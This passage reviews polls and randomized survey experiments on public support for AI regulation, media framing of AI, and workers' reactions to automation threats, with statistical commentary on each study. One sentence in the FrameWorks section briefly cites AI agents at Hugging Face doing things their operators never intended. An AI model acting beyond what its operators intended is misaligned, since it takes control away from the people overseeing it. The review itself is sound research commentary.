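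People who use AI often are more hopeful about it, but most still want more regulation. Navigator found that 40% of frequent users were more hopeful than anxious about AI, compared with 11% of people who rarely or never use it. It also found that 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, as did 57% of people who said they love the technology. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of people who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of those who had not used it at all.

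Even among people who expected AI's impact on the US to be "very positive", 43% told Annenberg in early 2026 that the government had done too little. So opponents of regulation cannot count on familiarity with AI to win people over. But these comparisons are between different people, so they don't show how starting to use AI every day would affect someone's opinion.

### Beyond the United States

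*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, covered 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7. Average support was well above the midpoint in every country. It was highest in China, the UK and the US, and lowest in South Africa and India.

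Support was higher among people who were older, richer, better educated, more knowledgeable about AI or more inclined to see it as risky. Ideology, gender, occupation and trust in government made no significant difference. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* interprets the occupation result as a sign that people in all kinds of work share the concern about losing jobs. The result may also mean that the survey's occupational categories were too broad to separate exposed workers from safe ones.

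Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment to find out which kind of regulation people prefer. Each respondent chose between two hypothetical proposals at a time. A proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either the government or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features were assigned at random, so the researchers could measure the effect of each by comparing how often people chose proposals with and without it.

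The choice between safety and innovation mattered most. Proposals that put safety first won about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over company authority and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

The 56% understates the preference for safety, because in some pairs both proposals had the same goal. If the features varied independently, that was half of all pairs, and safety proposals necessarily won half the time in those. Against an innovation proposal, a safety proposal would then have won:

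(0.56 − 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.62, or 62% of the time.

The conjoint experiment found a clear majority for safety, but far below the 81% who ranked safety first in Quinnipiac's poll. Some of the gap may arise because hurried answers pull conjoint results toward 50%, and because the experiment averaged seven countries, some with a weaker preference for safety than the US. Still, people probably favor safety less strongly when it is bundled with other things than when a pollster asks about it alone.

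The preferences also differed between countries and subjects:

- **Safety:** People favored it over innovation in every country, most strongly in the UK, Germany and the US. In China the difference was too small to be statistically significant.
- **Government authority:** People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred it. Brazilians slightly preferred leaving companies to regulate themselves, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.
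- **International rules:** Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, while the other five countries favored international ones.
- **The workplace:** The experiment covered AI in policing, warfare and work. For work, respondents had no clear preference between government and company authority, although this is the area where people fear job losses.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that policy in the major powers does not match public opinion, most of all in the US. The direction of the American result is convincing because many separate polls have found the same. Comparisons of levels between countries are less convincing. The survey company matched its samples to each population by age, gender and education, but people who answer long surveys in India or South Africa may differ from the rest of the population in many other ways.

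*Understanding support for AI regulation* used a telephone survey, commissioned by the German government in June 2023, that asked 1,506 people aged 14 or over whether there should be legal requirements for AI. Unlike the seven-country result for ideology, support in Germany depended on whether people intended to vote for the left or the right. It also depended on their view of the EU's rules. The results may differ because voting intention captures attachment to a party, which a left-to-right scale does not. Party loyalties could also matter more once there is an actual law to argue about.

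### What stated support leaves out

People who want "more regulation" may disagree about which rules they want. Quinnipiac asked in March what the federal government should do about AI-generated images and audio in political ads. Thirty-eight percent wanted a ban, 45% wanted advertisers to disclose them, and 11% wanted no regulation. Although 83% chose some form of federal regulation, neither a ban nor a disclosure rule had majority support.

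Many people also want the government to act on AI but doubt that it will do the job well. In May, 67% told CBS News that US policy probably or certainly would not ensure appropriate use of AI. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they would trust most as regulators, 48% included independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% the AI companies. Some people who want regulation may want someone other than the government to do it.

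People could answer these questions without having to give up a tool they use or pay more for a product. The answers also don't show how much people care. In Navigator's October poll, only 21% placed AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to address. High support can last for years without leading to a law. In Pew's 2017 survey, 58% favored limits on how many jobs businesses could replace with machines, and 85% favored restricting machines mainly to dangerous or unhealthy work, but Congress has enacted neither policy.

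Surveys taken at different times cannot show why opinion changed. Between Navigator's December 2025 and October 2026 polls, Americans heard about layoffs, fought over data centers, read warnings of extinction and started using AI more. Any of these could have caused the six-point rise in support for regulation, or partly offset it.

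## Experiments on what AI stories change

A survey experiment can separate such causes because researchers randomly assign what people read. In the experiments on AI so far, a few minutes of alarming reading noticeably changed people's beliefs about the technology but only slightly changed their support for regulation. Hopeful reading made people more optimistic but did not reliably make them want fewer rules.

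### Hopeful and fearful frames

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the earlier tests, run in March 2020 on 1,936 adults from a nationally representative American panel. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group then read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems (the social progress frame). Another read that it brings many dangers and could "spell the end of humanity" (the Pandora's box frame). A third read both, and a control group read neither. Participants were also randomly assigned to see pictures of everyday assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, friendly-looking robots or film villains such as the Terminator, or no picture.

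Respondents then said how far they supported developing AI, funding research with public money and banning the technology. On a combined scale from 0 to 4, where higher means more support for AI, the average was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.55 after both, 2.50 after neither and 2.41 after the fearful one. The gap of 0.18 between the hopeful and fearful groups is statistically significant. But each of those groups was 0.09 away from the control group, about one and a half standard errors, so the experiment was too small to show whether the hopeful sentence raised support, the fearful one lowered it, or both.

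Pictures alone, even of the Terminator, had no clear effect, but they mattered slightly in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the hopeful sentence with Alexa and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the fearful sentence with the film villains. This gap of 0.48 is between the highest and lowest of 16 combinations, each seen by about 120 people, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3. The two extremes are the pairings one would expect in theory, which makes a real effect more likely, though probably one smaller than 0.48.

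Longer texts seem to have larger effects. In a May 2024 experiment, Risa Palm and colleagues gave some American adults a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, and others one of similar length on its risks. Both articles covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. The control group read only a definition of AI.

Palm and colleagues measured beliefs about AI's future impact on a scale from 1 to 7. The article on risks lowered scores by 0.80, and the article on benefits raised them by 0.40. The researchers also measured, on a scale from 1 to 7, how important people thought it was for the federal government to regulate AI. The article on risks raised these scores by just 0.21, and the article on benefits made no significant difference. The article on risks also slightly reduced people's trust in science as a way of solving problems.

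The survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which weakens the comparison with the control group, who had no article to read. The final sample had 1,330 people in the control group, 829 readers of the article on benefits and 877 readers of the article on risks. If the three groups started out equal in size, the survey lost about a third of the people assigned to read an article. Those who stayed were probably more patient and perhaps more interested in AI, so those traits may explain part of the measured effect. The comparison between the two articles is more trustworthy because both groups of readers had to meet the same 30-second minimum.

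The articles also contained claims that many readers would not have known, such as possible uses of facial recognition, so the effects combine framing with new information. Palm and colleagues say they cannot tell which part of an article persuaded readers.

### Energy use and the messenger

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI's effect on energy use with 2,142 Americans. The positive text said AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more if combined with other policies. The negative text said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does in a year. Half of each group read that the information came from a scientist, and half that it came from a news article.

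Beliefs changed a lot. On a scale from −100 to 100, the control group rated AI's effect on the environment at 8.5, slightly positive. The positive text raised the rating by 20.5 points, and the negative text lowered it by 29.4.

Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, measured on the same kind of scale, barely moved. The negative text raised it by 5.4 points and the positive text lowered it by 4.2. Brodeur and colleagues state in their abstract that the positive text lowered support, but that estimate misses their own threshold for statistical significance. The negative text's effect meets the threshold only because they had committed in advance to a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction. A two-sided 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 11 points. The effect is still more likely to be real than not, but it is not firm evidence that a message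 about electricity creates demand for regulation.

Support for government subsidies changed more. The positive text, about buildings, raised support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, probably because it was in effect an advertisement for that policy. When a message describes a problem without mentioning a rule that would fix it, as most news articles about AI and jobs do, readers have to make the connection themselves.

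The positive text also raised people's willingness to pay for a chatbot by 8 points, although it did not mention chatbots. This fits Luccioni and LaCroix's complaint that such different programs are all called AI.

Whether the information came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference. Both are fairly neutral figures, however, so the result is weak evidence about sources that people distrust, such as the heads of AI companies, or about politicians whom half the country dislikes. Mitts and Raviv (2024) designed a more direct test in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*. In a representative American survey, they randomly varied the content and source of messages about racial bias in automated decisions, automation at work and the social effects of language models. They measured support for regulating AI through people's behavior as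 well as their stated views. Their abstract gives no results, so the evidence on messengers still comes mainly from Brodeur and colleagues.

### Human-like words

Some critics of AI coverage worry more about the verbs journalists use than about the stories they tell. If journalists write that a chatbot "thinks" or "decides", readers may come to see it as an independent agent and stop blaming the company that built it.

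In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this question on 815 Americans. Participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of seven or eight pages of edited news and explanatory articles, passed a comprehension test and then answered more questions. Half of the main packets used human-like language, such as referring to how models "think". The other half gave the same information in plainer terms, such as referring to the mechanisms behind the models. Some packets described large language models, and others the recommendation systems used by companies like Netflix.

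The wording made little or no difference on almost every question. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including views on who was responsible when AI caused harm, whether people would lose control of it and whether it would replace doctors and teachers. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favored no effect of wording on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

They reached this conclusion with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 7 in favor of no effect means that the observed answers were seven times as probable if the text changed nothing as if it had the kind of effect the researchers had specified. A result that fails to reach significance is less informative, because it might just mean the study was too small.

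Developers and deployers received about the same share of the blame with either wording. This is evidence against the idea that human-like words quickly shift responsibility from a company to its software. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a word like "rogue", which is more accusatory than "think", or of reading such language for years.

Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of articles on catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared its power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, those readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors for these changes were about 147,000 and 37, which measure the strength of the evidence that views changed, not the size of the change. The evidence favored no change in views on whether AI would replace human workers. It was inconclusive on whether views changed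 about people losing control of AI, the question closest to the packet's subject.

The Doomsday result is less certain than the result on wording because it has no comparison group, only the same people's answers before and after reading. Some may have changed their answers because they guessed what the packet was for. The result does show that the method could detect a change in views, which makes it more believable that human-like words had no effect.

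### Extinction and present harms

Experiments can partly test critics' claim that extinction warnings distract people from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five headlines with their opening lines, about either catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent across groups.

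The catastrophe headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale, which would support the critics. In the larger third experiment, the change was +0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. A simple average of the two is a drop of about 0.16, so any distraction from present harms is probably small. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses before collecting data, and with so many tests a few results will look large by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop in the second experiment fell just short of significance.

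People in these experiments thought present harms from AI were much more likely than catastrophe, but rated the two about equally serious if they happened. The University of Zurich's press release on the study is headlined *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, which leaves out the similar ratings for seriousness.

The study is good evidence against one version of the distraction argument, since reading about extinction does not seem to make individuals care less about biased software or lost jobs. But respondents could rate both dangers highly without having to choose between them. Newspapers have limited pages and legislatures have limited hours, so extinction could still crowd out present harms there without changing anyone's opinion.

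Campaigners also need to know which danger makes people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to compare 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Respondents saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. This method, maximum difference scaling, ranks messages well because respondents cannot rate them all highly.

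Messages about jobs ranked first overall, followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction ranked last. Extinction was the weakest theme across all demographics according to the paper's abstract, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 in the paper's results.

The researchers are campaigners who want the public to demand stronger rules, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for groups that its messages on AI risk could move to civic action. This gives them a reason to prefer findings that make mobilization look achievable. But they also take the risk of extinction seriously and say that early warnings about it moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see that message fail. The ranking probably reflects what respondents chose in October 2025, before the extinction warnings of September 2026, which may have made the idea more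 familiar.

A ranking also shows only how the 18 messages compare with each other, so it's possible that all of them persuade people or that none do. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and did not measure whether anyone changed their opinion or contacted a politician. Their focus groups give reason to doubt that the winning theme leads to political demands. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

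### Explaining AI instead of warning about it

In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that advises advocacy groups on language, tested ways to get people to see AI as something humans build and control, and as a source of social bias. The report recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and saying that AI "echoes" or "amplifies" the biases in that data.

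FrameWorks published the results in 2026 but ran its main survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, when many respondents had never used a chatbot. The experiments involved 7,867 American adults, and most of the changes were small. Explaining that people are involved at every stage of AI reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% to 6% compared with the control group. The "echo" metaphor had no significant effect on its own, but with an added sentence about powerful people it raised belief that biased AI causes harm by 6.5%.

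Some of these results may be due to chance. The FrameWorks Institute tested 32 texts against five sets of questions, with only about 225 people reading each text. That makes at least 160 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about eight of them would look significant even if none of the texts had any effect.

The surveys also asked about support for particular laws and how much AI regulation mattered to people when they voted. The graphs FrameWorks published to back its recommendations show changes only in understanding, not in support for policy. The most likely explanation is that the texts had little effect on policy support.

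FrameWorks considers it a success that its definition calmed interview and focus group participants' fears of AI taking over. But this is a success only if those fears are mistaken, which the definition does not establish. Software can do things its operators never intended without being conscious, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A frame that calms people can therefore also leave them with a less accurate picture of AI.

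### The effects side by side

The experiments used different scales, so the table also gives some effects as a percentage of the scale's range. For example, a scale from 1 to 7 has a range of six points, so a change of 0.21 is 3.5% of the range.

| Experiment | People | What they read | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | 1,936, US | One hopeful or fearful sentence, some with pictures | Support for AI (0 to 4) | Hopeful 0.18 above fearful (4.5%); pictures alone, no clear effect |
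| Palm and colleagues | 3,036, US | Article on benefits or risks | Belief about AI's impact (1 to 7) | Benefits +0.40 (7%); risks −0.80 (13%) |
| | | | Importance of regulation (1 to 7) | Benefits, no significant effect; risks +0.21 (3.5%) |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 2,142, US | Paragraph on AI and energy | Belief about AI and the environment (−100 to 100) | Positive +20.5 (10%); negative −29.4 (15%) |
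| | | | Support for regulation (−100 to 100) | Positive −4.2 (2%), not significant; negative +5.4 (3%) |
| Hou and colleagues | 718, US | Human-like or plain wording | 13 views about AI | Little or no difference |
| | 97, US | Articles on catastrophic risk | The same 13 views | More negative on AI's social impact and on safety testing; no change on job replacement |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800, US and UK | Five headlines on catastrophe | AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.25 to +0.28 (6% to 7%) |
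| | | | Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42, then +0.11; neither significant after correction |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063, US | 18 short messages | Most and least compelling | Jobs first, extinction last; no control group |
| FrameWorks Institute | 7,867, US | Short explanations and metaphors | Understanding of AI and bias | Mostly changes of 2% to 7% against control |

In the two experiments that measured both beliefs and support for regulation, fearful texts changed beliefs by 13% and 15% of the scale and support for regulation by about 3%. One reason may be that many people already wanted regulation, which left them less room to move. Brodeur and colleagues' control group averaged 42 on a scale from −100 to 100. Another reason may be that support for regulation also depends on other things, such as how much a person trusts the government to carry it out.

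Stories that change beliefs about AI may not lead to laws, because a story could persuade a large share of its audience that AI is dangerous and still add only a few people to those who want rules. Getting people to act may be harder still. A three-country experiment using real petitions found that political messages about AI made people less likely to take part.

### From the survey to the street

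All of these experiments measured opinions minutes after a single exposure, and none of the researchers surveyed participants again later. If support for regulation faded as beliefs did in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Palm and colleagues' effect of 0.21 would fall to between 0.06 and 0.14 by the next day.

Repetition works in the other direction, since people meet AI in the news every week. Suppose a fearful article raises support for regulation by 5 percentage points among its readers, one adult in five reads it, and a third of the effect survives for a week. The national increase would be:

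5 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.3 percentage points.

Producing the six-point rise that Navigator Research recorded between December 2025 and October 2026 would take about 18 such articles, each as persuasive as the first and with no further fading of their effects. That number isn't absurd, but later articles probably persuade less than the first, and readers also see hopeful stories that push opinion the other way.

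Only Bingaman and colleagues gave people competing messages. Those who read both the hopeful and the fearful sentence fell between the groups that read just one, and did not differ significantly from either. This is consistent with the two frames roughly canceling out, but the effects were so small that the experiment could not have shown much else.

The samples are another limit. Hou and colleagues, Hoes and Gilardi, and Brodeur and colleagues all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Paid participants may react differently from other people. They read carefully because they are paid to, and Hou and colleagues dropped anyone who failed the comprehension test. Experienced participants may also guess what a researcher hopes to find. Someone asked about AI and the environment just after reading that AI could use as much electricity as Ireland may partly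 be repeating the text. Bingaman and colleagues had the most nationally representative sample and found that their texts had small effects, but those texts were also by far the shortest.

*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* avoids some of these problems by reporting a field experiment, which randomized when real stories on subjects other than AI appeared and counted the Twitter posts that followed. Over a week, posts about the broad policy area rose by 13,166, which is 62.7% of a normal day's volume, or roughly 9% of a normal week's. The result shows that news can affect what people talk about outside a survey, but not that it changes what they want. The same method could work for AI if a group of newspapers agreed to run a series on layoffs in a randomly chosen week.

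Even a lasting effect in a field experiment would not show that the news caused the rise in demand for regulation. In *Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News*, Wlezien and Soroka examined American coverage of defense, welfare and health care and found that the media largely reflected the public and policy. An experiment rules out this influence from the public and policy to the news by design, so it shows the effect that stories can have, which may be larger than the effect they usually have.

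### An untested story

No published experiment appears to have tested a John Henry story. The closest work includes the Terminator pictures, which showed a menacing machine but had no human opponent or plot, and FrameWorks Institute's description of an "AI versus humans" way of thinking. This way of thinking leads people to expect AI to replace workers and to overlook the people who design and run it. It matches the outline of the John Henry plot, but FrameWorks found it in interviews and did not test a story built on it in a randomized experiment.

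There is also little evidence on whether presenting a message as a story helps. One of Trippenbach and colleagues' messages was a very short first-person story about a chatbot that seemed a good therapist until the speaker began to doubt what was real. Respondents disliked it so much that it pulled down the average for the whole mental health theme. This is weak evidence against stories, since it was a single message and respondents may have disliked its content rather than its form. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) reports an experiment on a civic issue unrelated to AI, in which stories grounded in personal experience earned more respect and trust than stories made up mostly of opinions but did not change people's positions. A John Henry story might likewise increase listeners' admiration for the worker without increasing their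 support for a law.

Researchers could use the 2025 programming final in Tokyo to test directly how the framing of an AI story changes opinion. One group could read that a Polish programmer beat OpenAI's model after ten exhausting hours, and another that the model beat 11 of the 12 finalists. Both groups would also see the full ranking, so they would have the same facts. The researchers could then ask both groups about regulation, retraining and unions, and ask again a week later. If the groups' answers still differed, the difference would come from the framing.

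## Experiments on the threat to one's own job

Most of the texts in those experiments described what AI might do to society. In most experiments, warnings about a person's own job did not have a larger effect, even though they give people a selfish reason to want protection. People who learned that machines threatened jobs changed some of their beliefs but wanted much the same policies as before. The main exception is a study that asked workers to estimate their own risk before showing them a figure for it.

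### Protection as insurance

The usual theory treats government help as a kind of insurance. The University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) outlines a version in which workers who feel that technology threatens their jobs demand more help, such as unemployment benefits, a job guarantee or retraining. People in safe jobs would not have this reason to support these policies.

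Suppose a scheme would cost a claims handler $3,000 in extra tax over ten years and pay her $20,000 if software took her job. If she thinks the chance of that is 10%, her expected payment is $2,000 and she opposes the scheme. If a forecast persuades her that the chance is 30%, the expected payment is $6,000 and she supports it. A colleague who already put the risk at 20% expects $4,000, so he supports the scheme both before and after the forecast, and a yes-or-no question would not detect the change in his belief.

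The theory therefore holds only if a warning changes what people think about their own risk and that belief changes which policies they want. Benefits compensate people who lose their jobs and retraining helps them adapt, but only limits on machines, which slow the change itself, count as demand for regulation.

Surveys often show part of the pattern the theory predicts. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) review this research in *Rage Against the Machine?* and report that most studies find more support for redistribution or unemployment benefits among workers whose jobs are more exposed to technology. Only a handful find more support for retraining. These are correlations, and exposed workers often earn less than others, which on its own gives them a reason to favor redistribution.

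### Warnings that changed little

Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, tested the theory in three studies. In all three, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), people's opposition to trade and immigration did not change when they saw evidence that automation threatened far more jobs than either. In a passage quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Zhang adds that the warnings did not "increase support for policies that will prepare workers for future technological disruptions".

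Haslberger and colleagues report that Zhang's warnings, some general and some about people's own jobs, changed people's factual beliefs about the risk but not their policy preferences. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, more cautiously call the studies inconclusive about policy.

Zhang and Anil Menon, a political scientist at the University of California, Merced, later tested whether an earlier date would make the threat more persuasive. Their experiment, described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups each read a different date, 2026, 2030 or 2060, by which experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. A control group saw no date. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's,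 rated their worry, and gave their views on policies including retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

Reading any of the three forecasts modestly raised worry about unemployment but hardly changed support for the policies. According to the university's summary, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but only the 2060 forecast raised worry by a statistically significant amount. Those two findings are hard to reconcile, and with about 610 people in each group, differences between the dates may be due to chance. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 seemed more credible. This is plausible, since in March 2024 the earliest forecast left less than three years for AI to learn most professional work, though the same text might be more persuasive now.

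The experiment was also too small to rule out the modest effects that stories about AI usually have. If half the control group supported limits on automation, a single forecast would have had to change support by about 5.6 percentage points for the effect to be statistically significant. The result is therefore good evidence only against a large effect on policy support. The headline of the university's summary also overstates the result. Many workers do worry about AI taking their jobs, and the experiment shows only that a forecast adds little to that worry.

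In other experiments, participants may not have felt personally threatened. Ladreit, in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, gave Americans a story about automation and found no increase in support for government intervention. Golin and Rauh attribute this result to Ladreit's information changing people's view of the economy but not of their own occupation. If so, the theory's first condition was not met, and the experiment could not test the second.

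Heinrich and Witko, in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, tried to make the threat more personal. Some people read about technology's effect on routine, repetitive work, others read about its effect on white-collar work, and a placebo group read about neither. Heinrich and Witko expected the news to raise support for regulating AI, most of all among people who read about their own type of job, but the responses were modest.

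### The same figure, opposite reactions

An experiment can also miss an effect because the same news is bad for some people and good for others. Suppose a confident warehouse worker thinks there is a 10% chance that machines will take their job within ten years, and a worried one thinks the chance is 50%. A researcher tells both that the figure for their occupation is 30%. If each moves halfway from their own estimate toward the figure, their new beliefs are:

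Confident worker: 10 + 0.5 × (30 − 10) = 20%

Worried worker: 50 + 0.5 × (30 − 50) = 40%

Suppose that each 10-point rise in perceived risk adds 3 points to a worker's support for unemployment benefits, on a scale from 0 to 100. The confident worker's support rises by 3 points and the worried worker's falls by 3. Both react as the insurance theory predicts, but their average support does not change. A researcher who compares only the averages of informed and uninformed workers would conclude that the information had no effect. To detect the effect, the researcher has to ask workers for their own estimates before informing them.

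Golin and Rauh surveyed 4,284 American workers aged 24 to 54 in March and April 2022. Each worker estimated the chance of losing their job, or failing to find one, because of automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average estimate was 35%, although 18% of workers said zero. About half the sample then saw a figure for their occupation and how it compared with their own estimate, in red if the news was worse and green if it was better.

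The figure was the average answer that workers in the same occupation had given to the same question in 2020, not an expert forecast. Some participants read that it reflected the opinion of people in similar jobs, and others read that it came from a study by expert economists at Oxford, who had in fact analyzed the 2020 survey. The stated source made no clear difference.

About 55% of those who saw a figure found it higher than their own estimate, but the average gap was only 2.4 percentage points. For every 100 points by which the figure exceeded a worker's estimate, support for redistribution rose by 0.22 standard deviations, a measure based on how widely people's answers vary. At the average gap, the effect of the changed expectations would have been:

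0.22 × 0.024 ≈ 0.005 standard deviations.

No survey of this size could detect that. Good and bad news nearly balanced each other, so simply comparing averages would have hidden the effect.

Workers whose figure was at least 50 points above their estimate changed their views the most. Their preferred average income tax rate rose by 4 percentage points, and they were 9.3 points more likely to intend to join a union or stay in one. Very bad news also seemed to raise support for government-funded training and income support, but it did not make workers more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation.

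The same group also wanted a much larger universal basic income. The reported increase of 77 log points would more than double an existing amount, but this measure is very sensitive to people who start at zero. The result would be about the same if 11 of every 100 workers switched from wanting no basic income to wanting $1,000 a month and nobody else changed their mind. The finding is therefore better evidence that some workers accepted the idea than that the typical worker wanted twice as much money.

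Good news did not reduce support for redistribution, so the effects of good and bad news only partly cancelled out. They almost completely cancelled out for training and income support, where very good news lowered support by 0.25 standard deviations and very bad news raised it by 0.29. Cancellation is a less likely explanation for Zhang's earlier results, because Zhang's warnings changed beliefs but not policy preferences.

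The experiment also shows that the correlations can mislead. Among workers who saw no figure, those with no fear of automation wanted an average income tax rate below 15%, and those certain of losing their job wanted about 33%. Yet a figure 100 points above a worker's own estimate raised the preferred rate by only 1.9 points, about a tenth of that difference. This is partly because people do not fully believe a number they see in a survey, but much of the original difference probably reflects other ways in which fearful and confident workers differ.

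Golin and Rauh examined 20 outcomes, so one or two of the changes they found may be due to chance. One of these changes was that worse news made workers slightly more likely to say they would not vote in the next presidential election. If that effect is real, a job threat could raise demand for protection while reducing the pressure on politicians to provide it.

For *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) surveyed 5,147 workers and job seekers in the US and Germany in early 2019. One group read that digital technology does not necessarily reduce employment, with evidence from a study of industrial robots in 17 countries. This message, which concerned total employment, reduced their worry about rising unemployment by about 0.15 standard deviations. It did not significantly change their worry about their own jobs, and their average demand for government help stayed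 the same.

The average again masked differences between respondents. Before the experiment, they had said whether they expected technological progress to raise or lower the value of human work. After the reassurance, optimists wanted less government help, people with neutral views wanted somewhat more, and pessimists' views on it did not change.

This pattern fits the insurance theory poorly. The pessimists became less worried about unemployment but wanted the same policies, while the optimists wanted less help without changing their view of unemployment. Arntz and colleagues speculate that some neutral respondents had thought the problem too big for any policy, and that the reassurance made government action seem worthwhile. The subgroups were fairly small, so the differences between them are less certain than the lack of change on average.

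To test behavior, the researchers also asked people how much of a possible $1,000 lottery prize they would give to charities that help the poor or improve education. The reassurance did not change the donations. A follow-up survey of 2,225 Americans four weeks later was inconclusive about whether the drop in worry had lasted.

### Paying the worker or slowing the machine

Golin and Rauh asked about taxes, benefits and training but not about limits on technology, so their results provide little evidence about demand for AI regulation. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in Spain that did include such limits. It distinguishes policies that compensate workers from "protectionist" ones that prevent technological change. Information about the risks of technology raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensation.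 Workers who want to keep their jobs may see benefits as a poor substitute.

*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, found a similar pattern. People who believed that AI harms consumers and replaces workers' skills tended to prefer policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt. This is a correlation, and the beliefs already followed party lines, so some respondents may have taken their view of AI from the political side they already supported.

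Support for slowing automation may depend on how fair people think an employer's decision is. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* with about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US. All read about a company introducing labor-saving technology. One group read only about lost jobs and wages, another also read in general terms about new jobs and possibly lower prices, and the third saw tables of specific gains and losses.

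People who read about the benefits thought the company's decision was fairer, especially when the benefits were vague. A price cut of 20% to 50% improved their opinion more than anything else in the tables. Yet all three groups wanted the same policies, with retraining the most popular, which shows that people's opinion of an employer can change without changing the policies they want. Because every group read about automation, the experiment cannot show whether reading about it raised demand for protection.

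The evidence on fairness is mixed. Magistro and colleagues describe an experiment by Jeffrey, *Automation and the Future of Work* (2021), in which politicized language about automation made people more likely to see the resulting inequality as unfair, which increased their support for redistribution. But in Ladreit's experiment, information about automation made people more likely to think that firms were justified in automating. The difference may be that politicized language, unlike a bare forecast, points to an injustice or someone to blame.

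### Using AI instead of reading about it

Reading that AI threatens jobs may be less convincing than watching it do the work. Haslberger and colleagues tested this in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts. They asked 504 to use ChatGPT for three office tasks and 537 to do them without it. The tasks were to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a difficult passage.

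The ChatGPT users were no more likely than the others to expect to lose their jobs to technology. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to see it as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. But they placed themselves further to the left politically and were more supportive of government-provided training. They may also have been more supportive of government-provided jobs and help for the unemployed, though that evidence is weaker.

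This contradicts the insurance theory, since demand for social policy rose without any increase in fear. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that the users felt safe themselves but realized that others might not be. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not preregister it, and the experiment did not test it directly.

Men and women also reacted in opposite ways, which the averages hide. The share of women who feared losing their job to someone better with technology was 13% without ChatGPT and 7% with it, while the share of men was 8% without and 10% with. Using ChatGPT raised men's support for unemployment benefits by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale and lowered women's by the same amount. Average support for benefits rose only because the sample had more men than women, as the researchers acknowledge. The increase in support for training also came entirely from men.

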